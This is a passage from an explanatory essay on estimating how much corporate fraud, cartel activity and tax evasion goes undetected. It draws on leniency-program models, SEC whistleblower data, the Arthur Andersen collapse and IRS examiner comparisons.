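Suppose there are 100 cartels, of which 20 collapse on their own during the year. The authority discovers a fifth of all cartels and investigates all of those. Without a leniency program, it has 20 cases, 16 against working cartels and 4 against collapsed ones. With a program, all 20 collapsed cartels confess, and each confession takes 80% as much time as an ordinary case. The comparison below holds the number of cartels fixed and assumes that the extra work cuts the chance of winning an ordinary case from 75% to 50%.

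| | No leniency | Leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency cases | 0 | 20 |
| Ordinary cases | 20 | 16 |
| Workload, in ordinary cases | 20 | 32 |
| Chance of winning an ordinary case | 75% | 50% |
| Cases won | 15 | 28 |
| Working cartels shut down | 12 | 8 |

The authority wins nearly twice as many cases but shuts down a third fewer working cartels. Its workload grows because a collapsed cartel used to take staff time only if the authority discovered and investigated it, which happened with probability qr, or 20%. Now every collapsed cartel takes a fraction w, or 80%, of the staff time an ordinary case takes. The workload changes by (w − qr)L, which is 12 here, so leniency adds work whenever w is greater than qr.

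The number of cartels will then start to change. Working cartels last longer, but fewer form, because a cartel that collapses now always pays a penalty instead of having a 15% chance of paying one. Harrington and Chang prove that if w is greater than qr and penalties are low enough, the number of cartels rises, even if the authority chooses its ordinary cases to keep that number as low as possible.

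The result reverses if leniency cases are quick enough to handle. Fewer cartels form, so the authority has fewer ordinary cases. It then wins a larger share of them, which discourages more cartels. A leniency program also reduces cartels where the authority had found almost none, because there is little ordinary enforcement to crowd out.

Harrington and Chang offer anecdotal evidence that the bad conditions exist. A former chief economist at the European Commission said that leniency cases seemed to take as long as other cases, and the Commission at one point had about 60 staff for 50 cartel cases. Chile capped fines at around $25 million per defendant when it was pursuing a suspected cartel in a chicken market with sales of about $1 billion a year.

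Crowding out is probably a smaller problem for reward programs. The SEC can ignore a weak tip, whereas the authority in the model takes every confession. A whistleblower can also report a fraud that is still going on. But tips and award claims take up staff time. In fiscal 2021 the SEC had 13 full-time lawyers in its whistleblower office and issued final decisions on 318 award claims. It also permanently barred two people who had filed hundreds of frivolous claims.

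### Designs that would give better answers

The simplest improvement would be to write down what the agency knew before it read each tip. A clerk could record whether there was an open inquiry, an earlier complaint or a planned examination of the same firm. Staff who had not seen the tip could then estimate the chance that the agency would have found the misconduct within, say, five years. The SEC already asks investigators how much each award applicant contributed, but only after the case has succeeded, when it is hard to remember how things looked before the tip. Call and colleagues, working from outside the agency, made a crude version of such a record by sorting whistleblowers by date.

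An agency could also track what happened at firms where it did not pursue a tip. If misconduct at those firms often came to light anyway, through a bankruptcy or another agency, then many of the tips it did pursue probably only accelerated discovery. The best-known example of an unsuccessful tip followed by later discovery is Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Harry Markopolos first reported it to the SEC in May 2000 and tried repeatedly over the following years, as Call and colleagues recount, but the SEC had not stopped the fraud when it collapsed in 2008. A successful investigation in 2000 would have counted as an accelerated case by the definition above, but it would still have been enormously valuable. The weakness of this design is that agencies mostly drop the tips that look least promising, so dropped tips are a poor guide to what would have happened if the agency had ignored the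 good ones.

Arbitrary differences in how an agency handles tips would get around that. Suppose it assigns tips to reviewers in rotation, and some reviewers are stricter than others. The strict ones pursue 20% of their tips and the generous ones 30%. Because of the rotation, the two groups of tips should be equally good on average. Suppose that five years later the authorities have caught misconduct, by any route, at 16% of the firms in the strict reviewers' tips and 21% of the firms in the generous reviewers' tips. Then

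extra misconduct caught ÷ extra tips pursued = (21% − 16%) ÷ (30% − 20%) = 0.5

Half of the additional tips that the generous reviewers pursued led the authorities to misconduct that they would not otherwise have caught within five years. Repeating the calculation after ten years would show how much of that misconduct they would have caught later anyway. Both estimates would apply only to borderline tips, which one reviewer would pursue and another would drop, and they would be wrong if generous reviewers also ran better investigations. An agency with more borderline tips than it can handle could avoid that error by choosing which ones to pursue by lottery and assigning them to the same investigators.

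## Which reports become public and how that biases the evidence

An agency could run such a lottery because it has every tip on file. Outside researchers mostly have to use public cases, which are a small and unusual share of employees' concerns.

### Where a concern can drop out of sight

Suppose a billing clerk at a chain of clinics notices that the chain charges the government for tests nobody performed. If the clerk says nothing, no record exists. If the clerk tells a manager and the chain stops the practice, there may be a record, but outsiders will probably never see it. Public evidence therefore underrepresents companies that handle concerns well. Most insiders who won SEC awards had raised the matter internally or believed that the company already knew, but in those cases the company's knowledge was not enough to resolve the problem.

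A tip to an agency is confidential. The SEC received 12,300 tips in fiscal 2022 and made 103 awards related to 70 enforcement actions, according to *Going Dark(er)*. The agency has never disclosed how often the office that first sorts the tips refers them for further investigation. The public learns little even about successful tips, because the SEC's award orders omit the defendant's name, the type of misconduct and the whistleblower's relationship to the firm. Whistleblower Network News noticed that two of the orders in fiscal 2026 also omitted the award amount.

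The clerk could file a qui tam suit instead. The court keeps a new suit under seal, hidden even from the defendant, while the Justice Department investigates. Suits usually become public eventually, but this can take years. Researchers who study recently filed suits will therefore see mainly those that moved quickly.

The government may also close the matter without acting, as it did with about 85% of the complaints in the first draft of Call and colleagues' study. If the company fires the clerk, the two sides may settle and agree never to discuss the case. Only a concern that gets past all these points ends up in a press release, a court record or a newspaper.

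Modest differences at each stage can multiply into a very large one. If a large case is 1.8 times as likely as a small one to get through each of four stages, it is more than ten times as likely to become public (1.8⁴ ≈ 10.5).

### How far a public average can be from the true one

Let x be some feature of a case, such as what it cost, and let s(x) be the chance that a case with that feature becomes public. The average among public cases is

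E[x · s(x)] / E[s(x)]

where E means the average over all cases, public and hidden. The top line weights each case's cost by its chance of becoming public, and the bottom line is the share of all cases that become public. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, half cost $1 million each and become public 5% of the time, and half cost $20 million each and become public 50% of the time.

| | Small cases | Large cases | All cases |
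|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Average cost | $1 million | $20 million | $10.5 million |
| Chance of becoming public | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Public cases | 25 | 250 | 275 |

The 275 public cases cost $5,025 million in total, an average of about $18.3 million. The true average is $10.5 million, so the public average is 74% too high.

Subtracting the true average from the formula gives the bias:

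bias = Cov(x, s(x)) / E[s(x)]

The covariance in the numerator is E[x · s(x)] − E[x] · E[s(x)], which is positive when costly cases are more likely to become public. If every case had the same 1% chance of becoming public, the covariance would be zero and the public average would match the average for all cases, apart from sampling error. A low rate of publicity therefore doesn't bias the average by itself. A larger sample doesn't remove the bias. With 100,000 cases in the same proportions, the public average would still be $18.3 million.

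A change in which cases become public can also look like a change in misconduct. Suppose a new program raises the share of small cases that become public from 5% to 20% and does nothing else. The public cases now include 100 small ones and 250 large ones, and their average falls to about $14.6 million. A newspaper might report that the typical fraud had shrunk by a fifth, although the frauds had not changed.

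The formula also works for yes-or-no features. Suppose 20% of people who report misconduct suffer retaliation, and 30% of those go public, compared with 3% of the rest. Of 1,000 people who report, 60 who suffered retaliation and 24 who did not would go public, so 71% of public accounts would describe retaliation. Public accounts from AI company staff may also overrepresent retaliation. Call and colleagues took most of their whistleblowers from retaliation complaints, so their sample is a poor basis for estimating how common retaliation is.

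A researcher who knew s(x) could undo the bias by giving each public case a weight of 1/s(x). The 25 small cases would count 20 times each and the 250 large ones twice each, which restores the original 500 of each type. But weighting cannot correct for a type of case that never becomes public, and estimating s(x) requires some information about the hidden cases.

### What the SEC stopped publishing

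The SEC's annual reports used to include some of that information. Platt found that the fiscal 2022 report left out six items that the agency had published for years. Besides the figures on new investigations and internal reporting, it omitted the share of award recipients who were insiders, the detailed origins of tips, the number of lawyers in the whistleblower office, and the number of tip-related matters the office was tracking. That last number had risen from more than 600 in 2014 to more than 1,300 in 2021 and was one of the few signs of what happened between a tip and an award.

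Congress requires the SEC to report only the number of awards, the types of cases and the finances of the award fund, so the agency was free to drop all six items. Another part of the law forbids it to disclose information "which could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". Platt argues that the SEC has stretched this rule to keep many kinds of harmless information secret, and that none of the six items could expose anyone. Platt is clearly right about the percentages. Knowing that about 60% of award recipients in 2021 were insiders would not help a company identify the person who reported it. The argument is slightly weaker for the origins of tips, because the SEC used to give an exact count for each country, and a company in a very small country might learn something from a count of one.

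Platt suggests the agency may have omitted the information because it had found its own records unreliable. If so, the older figures are also doubtful, including the number of award recipients who had prompted a new investigation.

Restoring the six items would not be enough to calculate s(x), because the SEC has never published the same feature for both successful tips and all tips. If insiders won 60% of awards, their tips were as likely to win as outsiders' tips if they also sent 60% of all tips, but 3.5 times as likely if they sent only 30%.

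Defenders of the program dispute the charge of secrecy. Whistleblower Network News and the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, obtained 1,034 pages of documents that the SEC had released to its critics. They were responding to a Bloomberg Law investigation and an earlier article by Platt, which argued that a small group of well-connected lawyers dominated the program. They were not responding to the complaint about the fiscal 2022 report. The documents showed that 64 law firms had represented successful whistleblowers, that more than 80% of those firms had never employed a former SEC lawyer, and that 54 award recipients had no lawyer. Where a law firm had represented a successful whistleblower, the SEC had identified the firm in all but three cases.

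The reply weakens the claim that outsiders have no chance. But counting firms gives a firm with one client the same weight as a firm with twenty, so a dozen connected firms could still have won most of the money. The count of 54 people without lawyers also includes only winners. Their success rate would be 10% if 540 such people applied, but 1% if 5,400 did. The evidence of openness also partly supports Platt's argument, because if the SEC could safely name the lawyers in nearly every case, it could surely publish a few percentages.

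The SEC's seven-page fiscal 2025 report still lacks five of the six missing items. On the sixth, the origins of tips, it names the five foreign countries that sent the most (Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China) but gives no numbers. Smoak describes the fiscal 2026 report as "thin on details" too.

The SEC publishes the types of misconduct that people allege. In fiscal 2025, 28% of tips alleged market manipulation and 27% alleged fraud in selling investments. The SEC gives no matching breakdown for awards and only describes four noteworthy cases. The breakdown of tips may not mean much, because two people sent about 12,000 tips that year and could have filled the largest category, which contains about 7,600, by themselves.

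### Longer offences get more chances to be discovered

An offence can also be more likely to become public because it lasts longer. If the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering an offence in each year it continues, they will catch 10% of those that last one year and 65% of those that would otherwise last ten. Discovered offences would therefore seem to last longer than average. The economists Levenstein and Suslow made roughly this argument about cartels, since a very short-lived cartel may disappear before anyone notices it. Others expected discovered cartels to be shorter-lived than average, because a cartel that escapes discovery can carry on.

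Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that either side can be right, and that there may be no bias at all. In their model, a cartel has a chance λ of collapsing in any year and a chance ρ of discovery while it is active. Its average duration is

1 / (λ + ρ − λρ)

Subtracting λρ avoids counting a cartel twice if it could have ended both ways in the same year. If λ and ρ are both 9%, cartels last 5.8 years on average.

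When λ and ρ are the same for every cartel, discovered cartels have the same average duration as all cartels. In a simplified example with 1,000 new cartels, the authorities discover 5% of the surviving cartels each year, and another 15% collapse unnoticed. In the first year 50 are discovered and 150 collapse, in the second 40 and 120, and in the third 32 and 96. Discovery accounts for a quarter of the cartels that end each year, so the discovered cartels are a fair sample of durations. Long-lived cartels have more chances to be discovered, but discovery also cuts cartels short, and the two effects cancel out.

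The bias comes from differences between cartels. Suppose half of all cartels last two years on average and the other half last eight, so the true average is five years. The comparison below assumes authorities are as likely to discover a cartel in the year it collapses as in any other year. In the first row, every cartel has a 10% chance of discovery each year, and the short-lived ones end sooner because they are unstable. In the second row, every cartel has a 10% chance of collapse each year, and the short-lived ones end sooner because they are easy to detect.

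| What differs between the two halves | Short-lived cartels discovered | Long-lived cartels discovered | Average duration of discovered cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 20% | 80% | 6.8 years |
| Ease of detection | 89% | 22% | 3.2 years |

The durations are the same in both rows, but the average among discovered cartels is 36% too long in the first row and 36% too short in the second. To tell even the direction of the error, a researcher would need to know why some cartels last longer, not only that some are harder to catch.

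A leniency program could remove this bias if every collapsing cartel confessed, because the authorities would eventually learn about every cartel.

### How large the bias is for American cartels

To estimate the size of the bias, Harrington and Wei used data on 224 price-fixing cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and that the Justice Department later prosecuted successfully. Almost all were discovered before the 1993 redesign of the leniency program. The cartels lasted 5.8 years on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 years.

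The researchers start with a wide range of possibilities for the average chances of collapse and discovery, how much each chance varies between cartels, and whether the two tend to go together. They first treat all these possibilities as equally likely, then give more weight to those that better predict the 224 recorded durations. For each possibility, the model also gives the average duration of all cartels, including the hidden ones, and therefore the bias in the recorded durations.

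The discovered cartels were fairly representative in duration. Their average could be as much as 15% too low or 10% too high, which puts the average for all cartels between 5.27 and 6.82 years. Harrington told Knowledge at Wharton that the small size of the bias was the biggest surprise. Differences in stability and in ease of detection bias the average in opposite directions, so moderate amounts of both largely cancel out.

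The result is reassuring, but it comes partly from the assumptions. Before the researchers used any data, their starting range already made a bias of more than about 22% in either direction unlikely. The data roughly halved that figure. The range also excludes populations where many cartels have almost no chance of collapsing or getting caught, because the average duration would then be infinite. If a few industries have nearly permanent and invisible cartels, this method would not find them.

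The estimate also depends on the longest-lasting cartels. When Harrington and Wei left out the 43 cartels that had lasted more than ten years, the remaining data added little to what they had assumed at the start. The same was true of cartels that began between 1985 and 2004, because the data ended in 2004 and many of the long-lived ones had not yet come to light. Cartels also probably began earlier than their official start dates, which are often the earliest dates for which there is evidence or dates that the defendants negotiated with the authorities. The model does not correct for this.

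Selection bias can be real but fairly small, at least in estimates of how long American cartels lasted, so dismissing all evidence from discovered cases goes too far. But the size of the bias could easily differ for the prices cartels charge or for accounting fraud, and the only way to know is to estimate it.

We also can't tell from durations how many cartels escape detection. Earlier researchers used durations to estimate that 13–17% of American cartels end each year, and many later studies treated this as the annual chance that the authorities catch a cartel. But cartels can also end for other reasons, so the figure is only an upper limit on that chance. Harrington and Wei estimate that about 17% of cartels ended each year. The authorities eventually caught every cartel if none collapsed by themselves, but only about 6% if the chance of discovery was 1% a year. In the simple model where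 all cartels are alike, both situations would produce the same durations among the discovered cartels.

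## Estimating hidden fraud from sudden increases in scrutiny

Cartel durations cannot show how much misconduct escapes detection, but a researcher could estimate it by comparing firms whose misconduct nearly all came to light with other firms. The clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, about a fifth of large American companies, became nearly such a group by accident in 2001.

Public companies must hire an outside auditor to check their accounts. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which acknowledged an SEC inquiry in October 2001 and went bankrupt within weeks. Prosecutors then charged Andersen with obstruction of justice, the firm collapsed, and its clients had to find new auditors. (The Supreme Court later overturned Andersen's conviction.) A new auditor had a strong incentive to expose old problems quickly, before it could be blamed for them. Journalists were also searching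 Andersen's former clients for another fraud like Enron's, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and surfaced between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the managers who started these frauds could not have taken the extra scrutiny into account. The comparison therefore reflects differences in detection rather than deterrence.

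### How the comparison gives a detection likelihood

Let A stand for former Andersen clients and N for other firms. The identity for detected cases holds in each group:

Pr(F, caught | A) = Pr(caught | F, A) × Pr(F | A)

Pr(F, caught | N) = Pr(caught | F, N) × Pr(F | N)

Dividing the second line by the first gives

Pr(F, caught | N) / Pr(F, caught | A) = [Pr(caught | F, N) / Pr(caught | F, A)] × [Pr(F | N) / Pr(F | A)]

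Now assume that fraud was equally common in both groups, so the last bracket equals one. Assume also that every fraud in a former Andersen client came out, so Pr(caught | F, A) equals one. What remains is

**Pr(caught | F, N) = Pr(F, caught | N) / Pr(F, caught | A)**

The likelihood of detecting a fraud in ordinary firms equals their rate of revealed fraud divided by the rate in former Andersen clients. If frauds surfaced at 2% of ordinary firms and 6% of former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

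The main sample has 353 former clients and 2,404 other firms, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues use four measures of misconduct. The narrowest covers shareholder lawsuits over frauds that an auditor exposed by resigning or refusing to approve the accounts without reservations. Another covers the SEC's published accounting enforcement actions. A third covers restatements, in which a company corrects its past accounts, but excludes corrections of clerical errors. The broadest covers shareholder class actions for securities fraud of any kind. The counts below follow from the totals and ratios in the study.

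| | Former Andersen clients | Other firms | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| SEC accounting actions | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |
| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Shareholder class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |

More misconduct surfaced at the former clients on every measure. Only the gap in SEC actions could plausibly be due to chance, which would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

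Dyck and colleagues' preferred estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It pools restatements with auditor-exposed fraud, because new auditors were most likely to find those. The raw counts give the same result, since 131 cases among 2,404 firms is a third of the rate of 58 among 353. But 168 of those 189 cases are restatements, so the estimate mostly measures how often ordinary scrutiny uncovers misstated accounts, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

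### From one in three to one in ten

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large firms were committing a securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing by the detection likelihood gives the prevalence:

3.4% ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10%

The 95% interval runs from 7% to 14%. By the same method, 8% of firms were committing the kinds of violations that the SEC's accounting actions cover, and 41% had accounts that needed restating. Dyck and colleagues warn against treating the 41% as severe misreporting, since much of it may be inconsequential.

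One weakness of the 10% figure is that it combines the 3.4% from class actions with a detection likelihood of 0.33 that comes mostly from restatements. Using the class actions' own detection likelihood of 0.47 gives a prevalence of about 7%. Dyck and colleagues used 0.33 instead because new auditors were poorly placed to find frauds outside the accounts. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's, which even a suspicious auditor was unlikely to notice. This is a good reason, but the 10% then depends on frauds like Sotheby's staying hidden about as often as bad accounting does, which can't be tested with the Andersen data.

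The estimate of fraud's prevalence has also fallen over time. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues put the likelihood of detection at 27% and prevalence at 15%. By 2021, they put the likelihood of detection at a third and prevalence at 11%. The 2014 draft also used a different method, comparing firms where six incentives and opportunities to detect fraud were all high with firms in normal conditions, and found a similar likelihood of detection.

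### Were Andersen's clients like other firms?

The two assumptions matter in different ways. Suppose fraud was k times as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere, and that a share c of it came out. The formula then becomes

true detection likelihood = observed ratio × k × c

If Andersen's clients committed 50% more fraud than other firms and all of it surfaced, the estimate of 0.33 would be too low, and the true rate of ordinary detection would be 0.33 × 1.5, or about 50%. If they committed no more fraud than other firms but only 60% of it surfaced, the estimate would be too high, and the true rate would be 0.33 × 0.6, or about 20%.

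There are some grounds for suspecting that Andersen had bad clients. According to *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality* (2011), the SEC had accused Andersen of issuing false and misleading audit reports on Waste Management in the 1990s, and the case ended in a permanent injunction. Dyck and colleagues cite research that found more manipulation of reported profits among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, Enron's home city, than among clients of rival firms' Houston offices.

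Most of the evidence is more favorable. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared how often the large clients of different auditors restated their accounts, and found Andersen's clients no better or worse after controlling for size, region, period and industry. Dyck and colleagues compared clients on eight measures for 1998–2000, and none showed significantly more fraud among Andersen's clients.

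Four of those measures are weak evidence because they count only detected frauds. If a lax auditor's clients committed more fraud but were caught less often, their rate of detected fraud could still look normal. The other four measures come from two scores that accounting researchers calculate from a company's published figures, using warning signs such as rising unpaid customer bills. These scores don't depend on detection, and Andersen's clients looked the same as other firms or slightly cleaner on them.

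Dyck and colleagues then repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. If Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud, the gap should have lasted. It disappeared for restatements (a ratio of 1.12) and SEC actions (0.98). For class actions the ratio was 0.63, so shareholders were still suing former Andersen clients about 60% more often than other firms. With only 53 suits, this could easily be chance. But if the gap was permanent, correcting for it would raise the class-action estimate from 0.47 to about 0.75, so that estimate is less reliable than the one from restatements.

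The later period also helps separate errors that would have stayed hidden from those that were only found sooner. If the new auditors had only found errors sooner, former Andersen clients should have had far fewer restatements left to make. They made about 52 in 2004–2006, compared with about 59 if they had restated at the same rate as other firms. That shortfall of 7 is small next to the roughly 34 extra restatements they made under scrutiny, so most of the extra ones probably corrected errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden, at least until 2006.

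Andersen had more clients than its rivals in utilities and communications, and fewer in banking and computers. Dyck and colleagues dropped one industry or region at a time to see whether any of them drove the result. The restatement estimate stayed between 0.30 and 0.40. The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud doubled from 0.29 to 0.59 when they left out communications and transport, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Those industries supplied four of the seven cases at former Andersen clients, so the 0.29 estimate depends on four companies and is not much use by itself.

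Smaller companies provide a better check because there are more of them. Among 7,553 firms below the $750 million threshold, the restatement estimate was 0.42, fairly close to the figure for large firms. The class-action estimate was lower, at 0.29, which Dyck and colleagues attribute to small companies having too little money to attract lawyers.

### Did all the fraud come out?

Not every former Andersen client got a new auditor. In perhaps a quarter of cases, the Andersen partner who had handled the audit moved to another accounting firm and brought the client along, so the person checking the books was the one who had approved them before. Blouin, Grein and Rountree found that companies at greater risk of managers serving themselves were more likely to cut ties with their old audit team. This helps the estimate, because new auditors tended to go to the companies that most needed them.

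Enron also made regulators and auditors more suspicious of all firms. Detection at the other 2,404 firms was therefore probably better than normal in 2002 and 2003, which again makes the estimate of ordinary detection too high. Incomplete discovery and this wider suspicion both lower the estimate of how common fraud is, so Dyck and colleagues describe it as a lower bound.

A later scandal suggests how incomplete discovery can be, even with close attention from the business press. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at the price on the day the company grants it. In the 2000s, it emerged that many companies had been backdating options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the price was lower. This usually understated the company's costs. Public records show the pattern of suspiciously well-timed grant dates, so Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2019), in *Revealing Corporate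 Financial Misreporting*, could identify firms that had almost certainly misstated their earnings, whether or not they ever admitted it. Only 11.5% of the firms with a 95% probability of a material misstatement restated, and 16.1% did with a stricter cutoff of 99%.

If discovery at former Andersen clients had been equally poor, the true detection likelihood would have been about 4–5%. That estimate is much too pessimistic, because backdating didn't force companies to change auditors and they could keep quiet about it. Curtis and colleagues found that restating was more common at companies whose finance chief had arrived after the backdating and at those with more independent boards, so disclosure depended partly on who was in charge. Still, the comparison is a good reason to treat the second assumption as a convenient limit rather than a description of what happened.

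The "lower bound" could be too high because all the frauds in the study are alleged, and restatements don't require any intent to deceive. A cautious new auditor might insist on correcting an honest judgment call that another would have let stand, and lawyers might sue a former Andersen client on weaker evidence. Such cases would add to the count at former Andersen clients and make ordinary detection look worse than it was. The 2014 draft mentions research that classified almost three-quarters of the restatements in one government database as unintentional. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) used 1,099 SEC enforcement cases to examine biases in four popular databases, and the draft draws on that work in preferring class actions, after filtering out the frivolous ones. The published study added restatements, which made its estimates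 more precise but less closely tied to fraud in the ordinary sense.

Newer work doesn't suggest that 10% is too high. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical model to estimate that 22.3% of listed firms are misrepresenting their finances. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the model covers firms of all sizes and starts from enforcement actions. The Andersen study is strong evidence that ordinary scrutiny misses a large share of bad accounting, but weaker evidence for the exact share of firms committing deliberate fraud.

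### Better checklists for restaurant inspectors

Detection also improved suddenly in Florida's restaurant inspections. Inspectors used to fill in a paper form with 55 broad categories of violation. From late 2003, the state gave them handheld computers that reminded them of about 1,000 specific things to check, such as whether the staff had rinsed detergent off the cooking equipment. In *Inspection technology, detection, and compliance*, Jin and Lee (2014) found that inspectors with the devices detected 11% more violations. They had estimated a 16% increase in an earlier version (Jin and Lee, 2013).

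The logic resembles that of the Andersen study. A restaurant that didn't know about the device would have been about as clean for its first electronic inspection as for its last paper one, so the jump in violations between the two measures how much detection improved. After that, the owner knows what to expect and may clean up. In the 2013 version, each previous electronic inspection of a restaurant reduced the violations found there by 3–5%. Jin and Lee treat this as an upper limit on how much the restaurants improved, since an inspector who expects a clean kitchen may not look as hard.

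The rollout makes the result more believable because inspectors weren't saving the devices for the dirtiest kitchens. Most inspectors in a district started using them on the same day, between January and March 2004 depending on the district, and a restaurant's past record had little influence on whether its inspector used one.

Jin and Lee could also check their interpretation against food poisoning outbreaks, a measure that doesn't come from inspectors. In 2013 they estimated that permanent use of the devices cut the chance of a restaurant-related outbreak by 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 7.6% per county per quarter. In the published version, they are more cautious about the restaurants' response, writing that it "may have" been gradual.

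An 11% increase in detection doesn't show how much inspectors still miss. They could have gone from finding 40% of violations to 44%, or from 80% to 89%. The Andersen study can estimate the share of misconduct detected because it assumes that scrutiny became nearly perfect for one group. The Florida study doesn't require that assumption, but it estimates only the change in detection.

Jin and Lee also report, in *A Tale of Repetition* (2014), that an inspector new to a restaurant finds 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, probably by paying more attention. A change of auditor may have a similar effect, but former Andersen clients had about three times the restatement rate of other firms. A new auditor's extra attention alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, and suspicion of those companies probably mattered a great deal.

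### What an evaluator of whistleblower programs could do with this

The Andersen estimate describes large American companies around 2002, eight years before Congress created the SEC's reward program. It includes frauds exposed by any route, so it is a baseline for detection as a whole. Applying it elsewhere is guesswork. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck speculates that the ratio is not significantly different in Canada.

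A baseline is still useful for working out how much a program would have to achieve to justify its cost. Dyck and colleagues take from earlier research that a fraud costs shareholders 25% of a company's value if it comes out and about 11% if it stays hidden. With a third of frauds caught, the average is

0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% ≈ 15.6%

American companies were worth $16 trillion in 2004. Reducing the share of firms committing fraud by one percentage point would therefore have saved 0.01 × 15.6% × $16 trillion, or about $25 billion a year. Dyck and colleagues compare this with the $19.9 billion that companies spent each year complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. To break even, a hypothetical whistleblower program that cost everyone involved a combined $1 billion a year would need to prevent fraud at only 0.04% of firms, or about two average-sized companies out of the 5,226 then listed.

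That threshold is low, although the costs per fraud are rough and competitors may gain some of what shareholders lose. The calculation also accounts only for deterrence. Because a fraud costs shareholders more when it comes out, a program that raised detection to 50% and deterred nobody would raise the average cost from 15.6% to 18% and appear harmful. An evaluator would have to add the value of stopping those frauds early.

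Measuring a program's effect on detection would take comparable shocks before and after it began. If the ratio of revealed fraud rose from 0.33 at the first shock to 0.50 at the second, that could mean detection improved by 17 percentage points, or that the extra scrutiny was less thorough the second time. For example, if the true likelihood of detection was 20% both times, but the first shock exposed 60% of the fraud in the affected firms and the second only 40%, the ratio would show the same rise.

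The estimates are also too imprecise to detect small improvements. If a second study were as precise as the first, the estimate would have to rise from 0.33 to about 0.51 for the increase to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and many worthwhile programs would have smaller effects. Even a clear improvement might be due to other changes between the two dates, such as new accounting rules.

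A possible second shock came in May 2024, when the SEC shut down the auditor BF Borgers. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024), this left hundreds of small companies looking for new auditors. The timing is right because the SEC's reward program was well established by then. The new auditors also had to redo old audits. But the companies were mostly tiny and traded outside the main exchanges, and regulators called the firm a "sham audit mill". Some clients may have chosen it for that reason, in which case they would have had more to hide than other companies from the start.

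## Estimating hidden misconduct from detected cases alone

Large auditors rarely collapse, so researchers have also tried to estimate hidden misconduct from ordinary enforcement records. Some write one equation for committing an offence and another for getting caught, and fit both to the same cases. Others adapt methods for estimating animal populations, using either the overlap between two lists of offenders or how long offences lasted. All of these methods use assumptions to fill gaps in the records, and different assumptions can produce very different estimates.

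### Two meanings of a clean record

A firm with no recorded violation may have obeyed the rules, or it may have broken them without anyone noticing. Statisticians call this problem partial observability. If p is the chance that a firm commits a violation, and q is the chance that an inspector catches a violation that exists, then

**P(clean record) = P(no violation) + P(violation) × P(missed)**

= (1 − p) + p(1 − q) = 1 − pq

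Suppose 40% of firms commit violations and inspectors catch half of them. Then 80% of firms have clean records, and a quarter of those are undetected violators. If 25% of firms commit violations and inspectors catch 80% of them, 80% of firms again have clean records, but one in 16 of those is an undetected violator.

The overall percentage of firms with recorded violations can't distinguish common misconduct that is rarely detected from rare misconduct that is usually detected. But because firms and inspectors differ, a researcher can let the probability of a violation, p, depend on the firm and the probability of detecting it, q, depend on the inspector. Each firm then has probability pq of a recorded violation and 1 − pq of a clean record. The researcher multiplies the probabilities of the observed records to get the likelihood of the whole set, then uses a computer to search for the values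 that maximize it.

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed this approach and set it out in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). A year earlier, Feinstein had applied it to safety inspections at American nuclear power plants, where a clean report could mean that the plant was safe or that the inspector had missed a violation. In that version, Feinstein assumed that an inspector finds either all of a violation or none of it. This simplification is reasonable for a broken rule but poor for tax evasion, where an examiner may find $1,000 of hidden income and miss another $5,000.

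### Comparing tax examiners

Differences between examiners are useful because taxpayers don't know who will check their returns. Suppose two examiners receive similar sets of returns, and examiner A finds evasion on 60% of them while examiner B finds it on 30%. All three columns below fit those results.

| | A misses nothing | A misses a quarter | Everyone evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns with evasion | 60% | 80% | 100% |
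| A's detection likelihood | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| B's detection likelihood | 50% | 37.5% | 30% |

The comparison shows that examiner A is twice as good as examiner B and that at least 60% of the returns contain evasion, but not how much evasion A misses. To estimate the actual detection rates from the relative ones, a researcher has to learn or assume something about the best examiners.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, studied 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited for a research program. Examiners found understated income on about two-thirds of the returns, weighted to match the population. In each year, 43 examiners handled at least 15 of the returns. Among these examiners, the share of returns on which they found understated income ranged from 25% to more than 90%.

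The model has one equation for how much a taxpayer evades and one for the fraction that the examiner finds. If an examiner found $1,000, the taxpayer may have hidden $1,000, or $2,000 of which the examiner found half, or $10,000 of which the examiner found a tenth. The likelihood adds up all of these possibilities, weighting each by how probable it is that this kind of taxpayer would hide that much and that this examiner would find that fraction. The first equation accounts for income, tax rates, and whether the taxpayer ran a business or a farm, so that examiners don't appear better at detecting evasion just because they were assigned many farmers.

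Feinstein found that examiners detected about 50% of evasion on average in both years. The total amount of evasion is the amount detected divided by the average detection rate, so

multiplier = 1 ÷ average detection rate

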